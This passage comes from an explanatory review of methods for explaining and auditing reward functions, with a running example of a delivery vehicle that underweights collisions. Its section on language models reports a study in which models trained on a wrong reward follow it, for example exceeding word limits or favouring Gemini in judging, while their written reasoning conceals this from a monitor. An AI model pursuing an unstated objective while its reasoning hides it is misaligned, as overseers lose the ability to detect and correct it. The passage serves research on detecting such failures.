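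The other 30 people saw the most similar real game image in which the agent had acted differently. These images often differed from the original in many ways, and participants found them confusing. The number who picked the flawed agent fell from 19 to 14, although this drop could be due to chance. Only 17% named the flaw, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing.

Explanations can therefore help non-experts find a hidden flaw that they would miss by watching. But this flaw was in what the agent could see, not in its reward. People also knew that one of the two agents had a problem, and they chose from four possible objects. The agent was blind to its ship in every frame, so each explanation could add a little evidence to the chart. Ten explanations would probably have missed a flaw that appeared in only one frame in 1,000.

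*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) tested explanations of crashes on a simulated highway. The method examines the last five actions before a crash and searches for a small change that would have prevented it, preferably one that would also work if the other cars had behaved differently. The trained driver crashed in 247 of 1,000 runs, and the method found such a preventive change for 89% of these crashes.

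They then divided 60 non-experts into two groups and showed each person ten crashes with explanations. One group learned which earlier action to change and what the driver should have done instead, while the other learned only which action to change. Both groups then diagnosed nine new crashes without help. The first group found the right action 42.6% of the time and the second 42.2%. The first group chose a correction that would have prevented the crash 17.0% of the time and the second 18.5%.

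The fuller explanations gave no measurable benefit, yet people rated them significantly more useful, detailed and actionable, and said the explanations made them more confident in their understanding. Gajcin and Dusparic call this false confidence worrying and suggest that the task may have been too complex for non-experts. No group saw crashes without an explanation, so the study does not show whether both kinds of explanation helped equally or neither helped.

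The method needs someone to define failure in advance, and it starts from a failure that has already happened. It could not be applied to the delivery vehicle's uneventful passes, even though the vehicle makes the wrong choice on every one. After a collision, the explanation might be that the vehicle should have slowed two steps earlier. That would be true whether the vehicle was badly trained or had the wrong penalty, so the study is evidence about diagnosing actions, not about finding errors in a reward.

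### When people do not know what to look for

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied reviewers who are not looking for a particular flaw. The researchers used image classifiers, which have no reward function but can learn to rely on a false cue. One classifier estimated a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand. The researchers had put a hospital tag on the training images of children who had not reached puberty, and the classifier learned to use the tag. Other classifiers assessed knee X-rays or identified dog breeds, and the other false cues were stripes and a blurred background. The researchers counted a classifier as flawed if adding the cue to other images changed its answer to the class associated with that cue more than 85% of the time.

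The experiments tested feature attribution and two other families of explanation. Concept methods measure how strongly an idea chosen by the user, such as "hospital tag", affects the model's output. Influence methods rank the training images by how much they affected a particular output.

All three families of explanations could indicate that the classifier relied on a visible cue when the researchers knew about the cue and looked at images containing it. Feature attribution raised false alarms, because it marked the tag even for a normal classifier that ignored it. The blurred background was much harder to detect with attribution or concepts, even for someone who suspected it. The researchers concluded that none of the families could reliably distinguish flawed classifiers from normal ones on images without the cue.

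That last conclusion rests partly on measures of similarity between the two classifiers' explanations. For the hospital tag, three of the four attribution methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42. The researchers describe scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so these scores do not show that the maps looked the same.

Their experiment with people is easier to interpret. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Some participants were warned about false cues. Without explanations, the median rating of the flawed classifier was 4. Each kind of explanation lowered it to 3 among people who were not warned, which suggests some doubt but not rejection. Only people who were warned and also saw the concept method's explanations rejected the classifier, with a median rating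 of 2.

A developer who sees explanations only of ordinary drives is like someone who inspects only images without the tag. In both situations, the flaw affects other cases, which the reviewer has no reason to check. But in the study, the tag was common in the affected class during training, and the flaw was a false association rather than a wrong trade-off. The study supports the claim that people overlook errors they do not suspect, but it did not test rare dangers.

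Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the similarity scores are hard to interpret and cannot be compared across families of explanation. They replaced the human reviewer with a second classifier, here called the detector. For each false cue, they trained 100 classifiers that relied on the cue and 100 that did not, all on images of simple shapes. The detector learned from explanations of 70 classifiers of each type, then had to sort explanations of the remaining 30 of each by whether the classifier relied on the cue.

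The detector was right between 57% and 100% of the time, depending on the images, the cue and the kind of explanation, compared with 50% for guessing. It did best with feature attribution on images of three-dimensional shapes, where it was right at least 98% of the time even on images that contained no cue and belonged to an unaffected class. A person looking at the attribution maps for those images would see no obvious sign of the problem.

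Both findings can be true, since an explanation may contain information that people cannot see in it. But a developer using a detector still has to suspect the right flaw. Cardozo and colleagues knew which of each detector's training examples came from flawed classifiers, and they tested each detector on the cue it had learned to recognise. To build a detector for the delivery vehicle, a developer would need many vehicles trained with right and wrong collision penalties, and so would already have to know the right penalty.

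### Adding a separate estimate of danger

A developer may know what counts as harm without knowing where the reward goes wrong. In *xSRL*, Shefin, Rahman and colleagues train two estimates for an existing policy. One predicts its future reward, and the other predicts its future safety violations, using a cost that the developer defines separately from the reward. Both estimates appear on a graph of the agent's strategy, in which each point is a group of similar situations and each arrow is an action. The graph could expose a danger that the reward ignores, because the risk estimate does not use the reward's weights.

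An experiment tested the method with 270 people and a simulated agent that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Participants watched the agent succeed, then fail when an attacker replaced some of its actions with harmful ones, and then succeed under attack when it had a safety mechanism. They answered questions about what the agent would do when the risk was high, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. They also said which of two agents was safer. The last column of the table averages the results for three safety mechanisms.

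| Explanation | Correct about the unprotected agent | Correct about the protected agent | Chose the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and risk estimates for single moments | 48% | 69% | 70% |
| Strategy graph without estimates | 60% | 74% | 84% |
| Strategy graph with estimates | 60% | 77% | 81% |

Most of the benefit came from the graph. Adding the estimates improved answers about protected agents by about four percentage points, made no difference for unprotected ones, and did not help people choose the safer agent. Shefin and colleagues think the estimates are useful mainly for debugging. They used the estimates to find high-risk situations and attacked the agent there. They then added a mechanism that replaces an action when its estimated risk is too high, which made the agent much safer under attack.

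The idea is relevant to a reward function that omits a danger or gives it the wrong weight, but the experiment with people tested an easier case. Participants had already watched the unprotected agent fail, and an attacker caused those failures rather than a wrong reward.

The graph could also obscure a rare danger because it shows each group's average risk, which a few hidden crossings would barely affect. A developer could avoid this by also listing the riskiest individual situations, provided the cost includes hidden pedestrians and the estimate for each situation is accurate.

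### When a language model explains itself

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. A second model, the *monitor*, can check this text for misbehaviour. If the text included the model's goal, it might reveal a wrong reward more directly than a chart would.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) tests whether explanations reveal a wrong objective by comparing pairs of models. Both models in a pair started as the same model and received the same prompts, but one was trained on a reward that matched the stated task and the other on a reward for something else. The experiments covered three starting models and three tasks.

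| Stated task | What the wrong reward favoured | Outputs that followed the wrong reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% |
| Judge two answers fairly, when people had rated them equal | Preferring an answer by Google's Gemini to one by Anthropic's Claude | 93–100% |
| Write code that passes every test | Passing some tests and failing others | 59–67% |

On average, models with the wrong reward followed it in 87% of outputs. Models with the correct reward produced outputs matching the wrong one 5% of the time, mostly through ordinary coding mistakes. The monitor read the task and the reasoning, but not the final answer, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task. It flagged only 18% of the outputs that followed the wrong reward.

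The reasoning mostly discussed the task in the prompt. A model might plan to stay within the word limit and then write three times as much. Models that judged answers rarely mentioned a preference for Gemini. In some of the coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which left the monitor nothing to check. A more capable monitor did better when the reasoning included a draft of the code or a long list of topics to cover, but it caught no more of the biased judgements.

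Yan and Hewitt also removed the word limit from the prompt, so that the instructions no longer contradicted the reward. On average, this made the wrong reward no easier to detect. A model can therefore follow a reward without mentioning it even when it has no conflicting instruction to discuss, which is relevant to considerations that nobody has put into words. But the wrong reward applied to every prompt, so the experiment did not test a trade-off that matters only in rare situations.

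### Training a model to state its reward

Yan and Hewitt propose a remedy that a developer can use without knowing the correct reward or what is wrong with the current one. Every ten steps of an ordinary training run, the developer saves the model's answers to 50 fixed prompts, together with their rewards. After the run, the developer gives another language model answers to the five prompts whose rewards varied most, and it writes eight possible descriptions of what the reward favours. The developer then puts each description into the prompt of an untrained model and keeps the description that most increases that model's reward.

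Training then restarts from the original model. Half of the sampled answers come from prompts that include the description, which leads the model to mention the reward in its reasoning. The model learns to produce the high-scoring reasoning and answers when given the plain prompts, so after training it mentions the reward even without the description.

After this training, the monitor flagged 85% of the outputs that followed the wrong reward, up from 18%. Two overall scores, which run from 0 to 1 and also penalise false alarms, improved as well. The score for recognising when an output follows the wrong reward rose from 0.13 to 0.37, and the score for recognising which reward a model was trained on rose from 0.17 to 0.59. The original 0.17 was below the 0.25 that a monitor would get by tossing a coin for each output.

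The gains were uneven. On the word-limit task, one model exceeded the limit in only 45% of its answers after the new training, and neither of its scores improved. False alarms also increased, especially for models that had learned to judge answers fairly. People had rated all the pairs in the judging task as equal, so the correct reward favoured a tie. The inferred description was that the reward favoured a tie regardless of quality, and the monitor mistakenly flagged this as a sign of a wrong reward.

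The training also leaves the reward unchanged. On average, the models still followed the wrong reward in 79% of outputs, although they did so more openly. A developer would have to read what the models wrote and then fix the reward.

The inferred description may be more useful than the retrained model. One description of the judging reward was "The reward function favors the response authored by Gemini, regardless of response quality." A developer who read that sentence would know that the reward was wrong without examining any reasoning. But the descriptions are not always accurate. One included a warning that a correct coding reward might reject valid but unconventional solutions, although that reward only ran the tests.

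This method would probably miss a rare exception. If a situation occurs in one prompt in 1,000, a random set of 50 prompts has about a 5% chance of including it. Even if the set included it, the describing model is instructed to state, in one or two sentences, a property that applies to every prompt of the same kind. The final description is chosen by average reward, so mentioning such a rare exception would hardly improve a description's chances of being chosen. To find an error like the one at the hidden crossing, the developer would have to collect such situations deliberately and ask for a separate description of how the reward treats them.

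## Methods that explain the reward model itself

A reward model usually returns only a single score, but a developer can choose what it scores and compare the results. Suppose two clips of the delivery vehicle are identical until one ends in a collision, and the gap between their scores is 10,000 times the gap between the scores of a quick pass and a slow one. The developer has then measured the collision penalty without examining the model's internals. It is hard to know which inputs to compare, and most methods for explaining reward models are ways of finding them.

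### Attribution on learned rewards

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, were probably the first to apply feature attribution to a learned reward function instead of a policy. They argue that a goal is often simpler than the behaviour that achieves it. For example, a passenger can predict that a friend will get them to the airport without predicting the turns. Examining the reward directly also avoids having to work out whether bad behaviour came from the reward or from unsuccessful training.

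In one experiment, an agent moved around a grid towards a goal square in one of two opposite corners. The true reward was 1 when the agent covered the goal and 0 otherwise, and the researchers trained a network to predict it from images of the grid before and after each move. A correct rule would find the goal in the "before" image and check whether the agent covers that square in the "after" image. But the attribution map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the "after" image. The researchers guessed that it had learned the shortcut of outputting 1 whenever that image showed no goal, since an agent standing on the goal hides it.

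They tested this guess with images they made by hand. When they erased the goal, the network gave a reward close to 1 even though the agent had not reached a goal. When they added a second goal, it gave a reward close to 0 to an agent that had just reached one of them.

Yet policies trained on this wrong reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward, even in a grid with two goals, because reaching a goal still earned slightly more than anything else. The wrong reward would fail in a more unusual environment, such as one with an object that deletes every goal, because the agent would head for that object. An attribution map can therefore show that a score depends on the wrong thing, but not whether the error will change behaviour.

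Michaud and colleagues found another shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest, where the network predicted the reward mainly from the score display on the screen. Without the display, its predictions became much noisier. In both cases, the map only suggested what the network was doing, and the researchers had to change the input to confirm it.

### Pairs of trajectories

Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, automate the search for revealing inputs. Each explanation shows two short runs that start in the same situation and then diverge, with the average reward for each. If a car earns 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane, a viewer may guess that the reward penalises swerving.

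The method rates each possible pair of runs on six criteria. In a good pair, the runs are similar but differ greatly in reward, and the pair is unlike those the viewer has already seen. It is also short, starts at a moment when the policy strongly favours some actions, and contains an alternative that a policy trained on this reward might plausibly choose. The pair's overall quality is a weighted sum of these ratings.

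One search algorithm builds the alternative run action by action. Before each step it tries several random continuations and picks the action that led to the best pairs. A simpler algorithm departs from the original run for three actions and then lets the trained policy continue. Both try every moment of the original run as a starting point.

The researchers tested the method on a reward learned from 1,000 expert runs in a simulated burning building, where the agent had to rescue seven people and reduce the fire. They trained a small neural network on 800 pairs and had it predict the rewards of unseen runs, rather than asking people what they had learned. Its predictions correlated with the actual rewards at 0.60 at most. Pairs from the more thorough search were the most informative, and random pairs were by far the least.

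The pairs clearly carry information about the reward, but 800 explanations, more than any person would study, still left much of it unexplained. Wehner and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to people or larger environments. The researchers also made the network's task easier by describing each run with 46 features they had chosen by hand.

The most important criterion was a large difference in reward. For the delivery vehicle, this would favour pairs in which one run ends in a collision, which would show the penalty directly. But a search would need to simulate about 100,000 passes at a hidden crossing to produce one collision. The developer would do better to stage the collision in the simulator, but would have to think of the crossing first.

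### Correcting a reward through its explanations

In *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein use explanations to repair a reward as well as to inspect it. Their example is a self-driving car whose training data include people walking dogs but never a dog alone. Several rewards fit these data equally well. One gives no weight to dogs, another favours stopping for people with dogs, a third favours stopping for people or dogs, and a fourth favours stopping for anything, including a plastic bag. The developer wants the car to stop for people or dogs, but the algorithm may learn any of the four.

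The method starts with a reward learned from ranked runs. A tester picks a situation from the data, such as a person crossing with a dog, and the software displays the reward there and how much each feature contributes to it. If "dog" contributes almost nothing, the tester rejects the explanation. The software then displays the explanation for another reward that is consistent with the data, and the tester chooses the explanation closer to the right reasoning. The algorithm learns the reward again from both the ranked runs and the tester's choices, and the process repeats until the tester accepts the explanations in every test situation.

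The tester can therefore find out what the car would do about a lone dog by examining a scene in which the dog has an owner. Watching the car drive in that scene would not reveal the problem, because stopping scores highest there under all four rewards.

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, one form of attribution lists the weights. A tester who could write the correct list would identify the reward in one step. Choosing between two lists is easier. Under idealised assumptions, each choice eliminates half of the remaining candidate rewards on average, so seven choices eliminate about 99%. The experiments used 64 choices for weighted sums and 256 for neural networks.

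In one of the five simulated tasks, the agent had to cross terrain containing lava that never appeared in training. It averaged −7.72 on new terrain with a reward learned only from ranked runs, and −2.50, the best possible result, with feedback on explanations. Collecting more ranked runs would not have achieved this. In a separate test, the accuracy of rewards learned only from ranked runs stopped improving after 128 runs, because further runs contained nothing new about unfamiliar situations.

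The kind of explanation also mattered. In the task with dogs, ordinary rankings gave an average of −4.19 and the best explanations gave −2.01, close to the optimum of −2.00. Attribution maps that showed only the size of each contribution gave −15.6. The tester could see from these maps that dogs mattered, but not whether the reward for encountering one was positive or negative.

The lava result is an encouraging sign that testers can find terms missing from a learned reward, but it depended on the software listing "lava" as a feature. Because lava was listed, a tester could notice that its weight was wrong even though no training run contained any. A reward that takes camera images as input has no such list, and a list that omitted the hazard would not lead a tester to check for it.

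A weight of the wrong size is harder to catch. For weighted sums, Mahmud and colleagues compared explanations by the angle between their lists of weights. A list with 1 for a delay and 10,000 for a collision has a cosine similarity of 0.999999995 to a list with 1 and 1,000,000, where 1 means the same direction. A check that tolerates small differences would accept either penalty. The method also assumes that the tester always answers correctly, and a person choosing between these two lists would need to know how many delays a collision is worth.

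### Scoring every one-word answer

Language models allow a different kind of search, because a developer can list every short answer. These models read and write text in *tokens*, which are usually words or parts of words. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten publicly available reward models score every possible single-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Depending on the model, there were about 128,000 or 256,000 answers, including fragments of computer code.

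Two models from the same developer produced very different rankings. One ranked "LOVE" first and "wonder" and "hope" highly, with mostly slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The other ranked "freedom" first and had mostly fragments of code at the bottom. Across all ten models, rankings were more alike when the models had similar positions on a public leaderboard. Rankings also varied with the language model each reward model was built from, which suggests that reward models inherit some of their preferences from before they are trained on human judgements.

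The search found unintended preferences. In most of the ten models, more common words tended to score higher, and in several this held after the researchers accounted for how positive or negative the words were. Some models also gave very low scores to words for Black people and gay people. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear disproportionately in the unsafe answers that raters reject, so training against harmful content may have taught the models to penalise the words themselves.

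To compare the models with people, the researchers used a website whose visitors choose between pairs of Wikipedia topics. The models' rankings of more than 7,000 topics had an average correlation of 0.29 with the visitors' ranking and 0.55 with one another. "Black people" came about 203rd in the visitors' ranking but 6,591st on average in the models'. The visitors were not a representative sample, so their ranking can't be treated as correct. But the disagreement among the models doesn't depend on the visitors, and it means that testing one reward model is a poor guide to how another will behave.

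When the question asked for the greatest or best thing, the reward models' scores differed more among positive words than among negative ones. Asking for the worst thing reversed this on average, though only in five of the ten models. The researchers suggest that reward models may be less sensitive to differences among bad answers because developers normally ask raters which answer is better. Such a weakness would matter for dangerous outcomes, but the researchers did not test whether asking raters which answer is worse would help. The models also agreed less with people about the 100 lowest-ranked topics (a correlation of 0.08) than about the 100 highest-ranked (0.19).

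The search covered every single-token answer, but only to the questions the researchers asked. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are already about 16 billion two-token answers. For longer answers, they used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. This can find extreme examples, but the researchers cannot know whether it has found them all.

### Biases that an internal edit can remove

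A developer who finds an unwanted preference in a reward model may be able to remove it without retraining the model. In March 2026, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested this in *One Bias After Another* on five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art.

Just before producing a score, a reward model represents the answer as a long list of numbers, $h$. The researchers collected these lists for pairs of answers that differed in one respect, such as whether a plain answer began with "I'm not entirely sure". Subtracting the average list for one kind of answer from the average for the other, and scaling the result to length 1, gives a direction $p$ that represents hedging. They then removed that direction before the model computed its score:

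$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the edit removes everything that lies along $p$, and a smaller value removes part of it.

| Bias | Before the edit | Result of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The oldest model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them | Smaller gap between long and short correct answers |
| Uncertainty | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was hedged | Smaller penalty for hedging in all five models |
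| Position in a list of options | Deviations of 2–28% across positions | Significant reduction in three models |
| Agreement with the user | Models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24–63% of cases | No reduction without other costs |
| Style of particular language models | Weak correlations with the score, about 0.1 on average and up to 0.4 | Too entangled with content for a simple edit |

The length result shows that correcting a bias can create the opposite one. Developers had trained the newer models on data selected to discourage long answers, and these models sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

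The preference for agreeing with the user was much harder to correct. The researchers used only questions that a model could answer correctly by itself, then added a suggestion from the user. Reducing the preference for wrong suggestions also reduced the preference for correct ones or did other damage. Inside the model, the direction for agreement overlaps with signals that help to recognise a good answer.

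Even when the edit reduces a bias, it can also remove something useful that shares the same direction. In one model, completely removing the directions for stated confidence raised the match between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. In another, it lowered the match from 0.35 to 0.13, although removing half left it unchanged.

Fein and colleagues checked for wider damage by measuring accuracy on RewardBench2, a general benchmark for reward models. Removing the directions for length, position and uncertainty together lowered average accuracy from 70.1% to 69.3%, well within the drop of five percentage points they allowed. Because rare safety cases barely affect average accuracy, a reward model could get much worse at them and still stay within that limit.

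*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a later method, first learns edits that reduce a reward model's dependence on attributes such as length and confidence. For each new dataset, it then selects edits for the attributes that most affect the scores there. Across five reward models, this improved average accuracy on three bias benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. But it can select only from attributes that a developer has named in advance.

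Both methods weaken preferences that are too strong, whereas the delivery vehicle's reward gives too little weight to collisions. In principle, the formula above could also strengthen a preference. Setting $\alpha = -99$ would multiply the part of $h$ along a "collision" direction by 100. Fein and colleagues tried only values of $\alpha$ that weaken or reverse a direction. This repair would also work only if the model had a collision direction.

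### Testing reasons by rewriting the answer

Someone still has to suggest which preferences to look for. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model, called the explainer, to do this, and test its suggestions against the reward model. The explainer receives two answers to the same question, along with which one scored higher, and proposes reasons for the higher score, such as "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity."

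For each proposed reason, another language model adds the behaviour described to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The reward model then scores the edited answers, and the reason passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. The researchers train the explainer to produce reasons like those that passed and to avoid those that failed.

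The experiments tested three explainers on each of three reward models, with 300 new pairs of answers per test. After training, 38–48% of the explainers' reasons passed both tests, compared with 35–38% of reasons written by GPT-4o. An older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes had a pass rate of 19–23%. About 25% of reasons would pass if edits moved each score up or down at random, so the improvement is real, but most individual explanations are still unreliable. A developer should run both tests on any explanation that matters instead of trusting the explainer's track record.

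Passing is not conclusive either, because an edit can change more than the stated behaviour. One published example tests whether the reward model favours naming the source of information. The edit changes the answer "FM system" to "According to the statement, FM systems." The score rises by 1.2, but the edit also corrects a singular to a plural. Statistical tests that vary the wording in other ways can help separate such effects.

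Another example shows how an explanation can pass both tests and still miss the main problem. The question was to solve $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$. The higher-scoring answer gave $v = 24$ after several steps of working, and the lower-scoring answer gave $v = 4$ without any. The explainer proposed that the reward model favoured showing the steps, restating the equation and simplifying along the way, and all three reasons passed. But the correct answer is $v = -1$. None of the reasons mentions that both answers were wrong, because the explainer was looking for differences between them.

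He and colleagues also used the explainer to look for general biases. From 50 pairs of answers, they identified six patterns that one reward model seemed to favour for no good reason:

- padding
- polished language
- repeating details from the question
- adding related topics that nobody asked about
- sounding decisive
- quoting precise uncertainty ranges.

They then added these patterns to answers that people had rejected, and trained the reward model to keep scoring the altered answers below the preferred ones. Accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the discovered patterns account for less than a third of the gain.

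Some shortcuts are visible in the data before anyone trains a reward model. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) has a language model propose surface patterns as short programs, then tests statistically which ones predict the label. It applies this method to RewardBench2, the benchmark that Fein and colleagues used to check their edits. In the sample from the benchmark's safety part, apologetic refusals predicted the label perfectly, and the odds of that label were 161 times as high with an apology as without. A reward model could therefore get many of these items right by recognising the wording of a refusal, without judging the danger in the request. This makes a good score on the safety part weak evidence that a model gives danger the right weight.

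This finding concerns the benchmark, and Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any reward model uses the shortcut. A model may not use a pattern even if it is strong in the data. In their work on another task, one pattern had an odds ratio of 10, but removing it from the text had no reliable effect on either of the two classifiers they tested. Their programs are also limited to surface patterns in the text, such as particular words, lengths and formatting.

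### When the reward leaves the danger out

All these methods connect something in the input to a change in the score. Suppose the delivery vehicle's reward penalises collisions only with people whom the sensors had already detected. Attribution would highlight pedestrians in view, and a pair of trajectories could show a large penalty for hitting one. Both explanations would be correct, but neither would include a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, because that pedestrian has no effect on the score.

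A developer who thinks of the hidden pedestrian can expose the gap with a few staged clips. Hitting someone in plain view lowers the score by 10,000 compared with an otherwise identical clip without a collision, but hitting someone who has just stepped out from behind the van does not change the score. A missing penalty is easier to interpret than one of the wrong size, because reviewers may disagree about whether the penalty should be 10,000 or 1,000,000, but none of them will argue that it should be zero.

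The same test works for language models. A developer can write two answers to a medical question that differ only in whether they warn that two medicines are dangerous together. If the reward model scores both answers equally across many such pairs, it is ignoring the warning.

The developer must change something that ought to affect the reward. Removing the parked van from a clip in which nobody steps out might not change the score even under the intended reward, because a reward can penalise collisions when they happen and leave the policy to learn where they are likely. If the reward model scores the approach itself, removing the van should raise the score by 10 units under the intended reward, by 0.1 under the learned one, and not at all under a reward that does not account for hidden pedestrians.

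A few pairs of clips would be enough to show a shortfall from 10 units, but distinguishing 0.1 from zero takes many more. If irrelevant details such as lighting typically shift the difference by about 1 unit, the developer would need around 400 pairs before an average of 0.1 was twice its standard error. The distinction matters because a weight that is too small needs increasing, while a missing term needs new data or a new input.

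None of these methods would have led the developer to vary the hidden pedestrian. The method of Mahmud and colleagues came closest, because their software listed every feature, including those that had not appeared in training. But someone would first have to add "pavement hidden from view" to the delivery vehicle's list.

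## Auditing a reward function

Attribution maps and staged clips can show how a reward model responds to danger, but not how it should respond. A reward audit compares the reward function with an independent standard, such as a judgement that nearly everyone shares, an accepted accident rate or a second reward function that people already trust. Several of these comparisons require only arithmetic, so a developer can make them before training any policy.

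### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues proposed eight checks for reward functions. They treat failing any of the first four as a fault, and failing any of the last four as a warning to look more closely.

| Check | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward contains hints about how to drive, and nobody has shown that these are harmless |
| Ordering | The reward ranks two drives in the opposite order from nearly everyone |
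| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people do |
| Loopholes | A trained policy repeatedly does something bad that the reward encourages |
| Missing attributes | The reward leaves out an outcome that people care about |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome, as when a collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both cover damage to the car |
| Trial and error | The designers adjusted the reward until the trained policy looked right |
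| Incomplete description | The designers have not written down the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step or when a run ends |

Only the loophole check starts from a trained policy. Even then, the auditor decides by comparing the return for a drive with the bad behaviour to the return for the same drive without it. If the first return is higher, the reward probably has a loophole.

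Designers often add hints to a reward function because they speed up learning. For example, they reward a car directly for staying in the middle of the lane, which is usually good driving. But a hint can change which policy is best. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a small bonus for every time step without a collision among the reward terms in use. A parked car would collect this bonus, and a car that took twice as long over a trip would collect twice as much. Knox and colleagues recommend defining hints separately from the true reward, reporting both totals, and using only kinds of hint that provably leave the best policy unchanged.

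Designing a reward by trial and error is a warning sign because it fits the reward to the routes, algorithm and length of training that the designers happened to use. It also would not help with the delivery vehicle's hidden crossings, because nearly every pass there looks uneventful.

### Ranking a crash against staying parked

The ordering check requires two drives that people would rank without hesitation. Knox and colleagues chose one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one in which the car never leaves its parking space.

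A hypothetical reward function gives 1 unit per kilometre and subtracts 100 for a crash. On a 10 km trip, arriving safely earns 10 units, staying parked earns 0, and crashing halfway earns 5 − 100 = −95. The crash therefore ranks below staying parked, as it should. If the penalty were 4, the crash would earn 1 unit and rank above staying parked.

This check catches only gross errors, since any penalty above 5 would pass. Its advantage over most audits is that people don't have to agree on how bad a crash is.

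### Converting the penalty into kilometres per crash

The risk-tolerance check measures the size of the penalty. The auditor finds the probability of success $p$ at which the reward rates a gamble between a safe arrival and a crash equal to staying parked. Writing $G$ for the return of a drive,

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrival}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}).$$

With the invented reward, this becomes $0 = 10p - 95(1-p)$, so $p = 95/105$, or about 90%. Driving therefore has a higher expected reward than staying parked even if the car crashes on one trip in eleven.

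This is easier to judge in kilometres. At the indifference point, the car makes 9.5 successful trips for each crash, covering 95 km, and drives another 5 km before it crashes, so there is one crash per 100 km. With a reward of 1 unit per kilometre and a crash penalty above 5 units, the penalty always equals the number of kilometres per crash at the indifference point. Someone who thinks a car should drive at least a million kilometres per crash should therefore want a penalty of at least a million units.

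The audit's result depends on which safe alternative the auditor picks. Suppose the delivery vehicle earns 50 units for a completed delivery and has a learned collision penalty of 10,000. Making deliveries then scores higher than staying at the depot as long as there is less than one collision per 200 successful deliveries. Slowing at a hidden crossing reduces the reward by only 1 unit, so driving through at full speed scores higher only if it adds less than a 1 in 10,000 risk of collision. An auditor who tested only one of these choices could miss a problem with the other.

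Money is another outside standard. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every part of a driving reward in a currency, which would remove the need for separate weights. They note that the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. Suppose that slowing at a hidden crossing takes four seconds and the vehicle's time is worth $30 an hour. One unit is then worth about 3 cents, so the learned penalty for hitting a person is about $330 and the intended penalty is about $33,000. By the department's figure, the intended penalty is also too low if more than about one collision in 350 is fatal.

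### What surveys of driving rewards found

Knox and colleagues applied their checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail. The calculations above were possible for nine of the ten. Seven of those nine reward functions ranked crashing halfway through a trip above staying parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- to 17-year-old driver in the United States would have been acceptable.

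Two caveats apply to the 2,000-fold gap, but neither makes it much less serious. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, based on research that put the extra risk from alcohol at 37 times. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, which shouldn't be judged by road standards.

Developers have a practical reason to set crash penalties low. A policy crashes often early in training, so under a realistic penalty it may correctly learn not to move, and then never get better at driving. Knox and colleagues answer that developers can start from a competent policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. In the second case, the auditor should test the final penalty.

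The survey covers research papers up to about 2021, so it offers little evidence about current commercial vehicles. A later survey, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024), found that most of the rewards it reviewed still added their terms together. Many left out comfort, and none adapted to the driving context. The simplest collision term gave a gentle bump the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. One alternative multiplies the penalty by v² + 0.5, where v is the speed, which makes a crash at a speed of 15 about 150 times as bad as one at a speed of 1.

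Abouelazm and colleagues did not repeat the calculations of kilometres per crash, so their survey does not show whether risk tolerance has improved. They looked for ways to validate driving rewards and found only the eight checks. They criticised these because a person cannot work through every way a reward might encourage bad behaviour in a task as complex as driving. They suggested that programs that generate critical traffic scenarios could be a first step towards automating this work.

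The result of a check can depend on what it assumes happens after a crash. In the more recent *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), simulated drivers earn 1 point for reaching their goal and lose 0.75 for each collision and each time they leave the road. A driver that crashes and stops gets −0.75, less than the 0 it would get for staying parked, so the reward passes the ordering check. But runs in this simulator continue after a collision, and a driver that hits something once and then reaches its goal gets 0.25, which is better than staying parked. Even if crashes did end the trip, a driver that crashed on four trips out of seven and reached its goal on the other three would average 0, the same as staying parked.

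That tolerance may be acceptable in a simulator, where no one gets hurt. The figure also does not predict how often the trained drivers crash. If a driver has to sacrifice little to avoid collisions, it will avoid nearly all of them even under a lenient reward. The leniency affects behaviour only where safety requires a real sacrifice, as at the hidden crossing.

### Running the checks on a reward model

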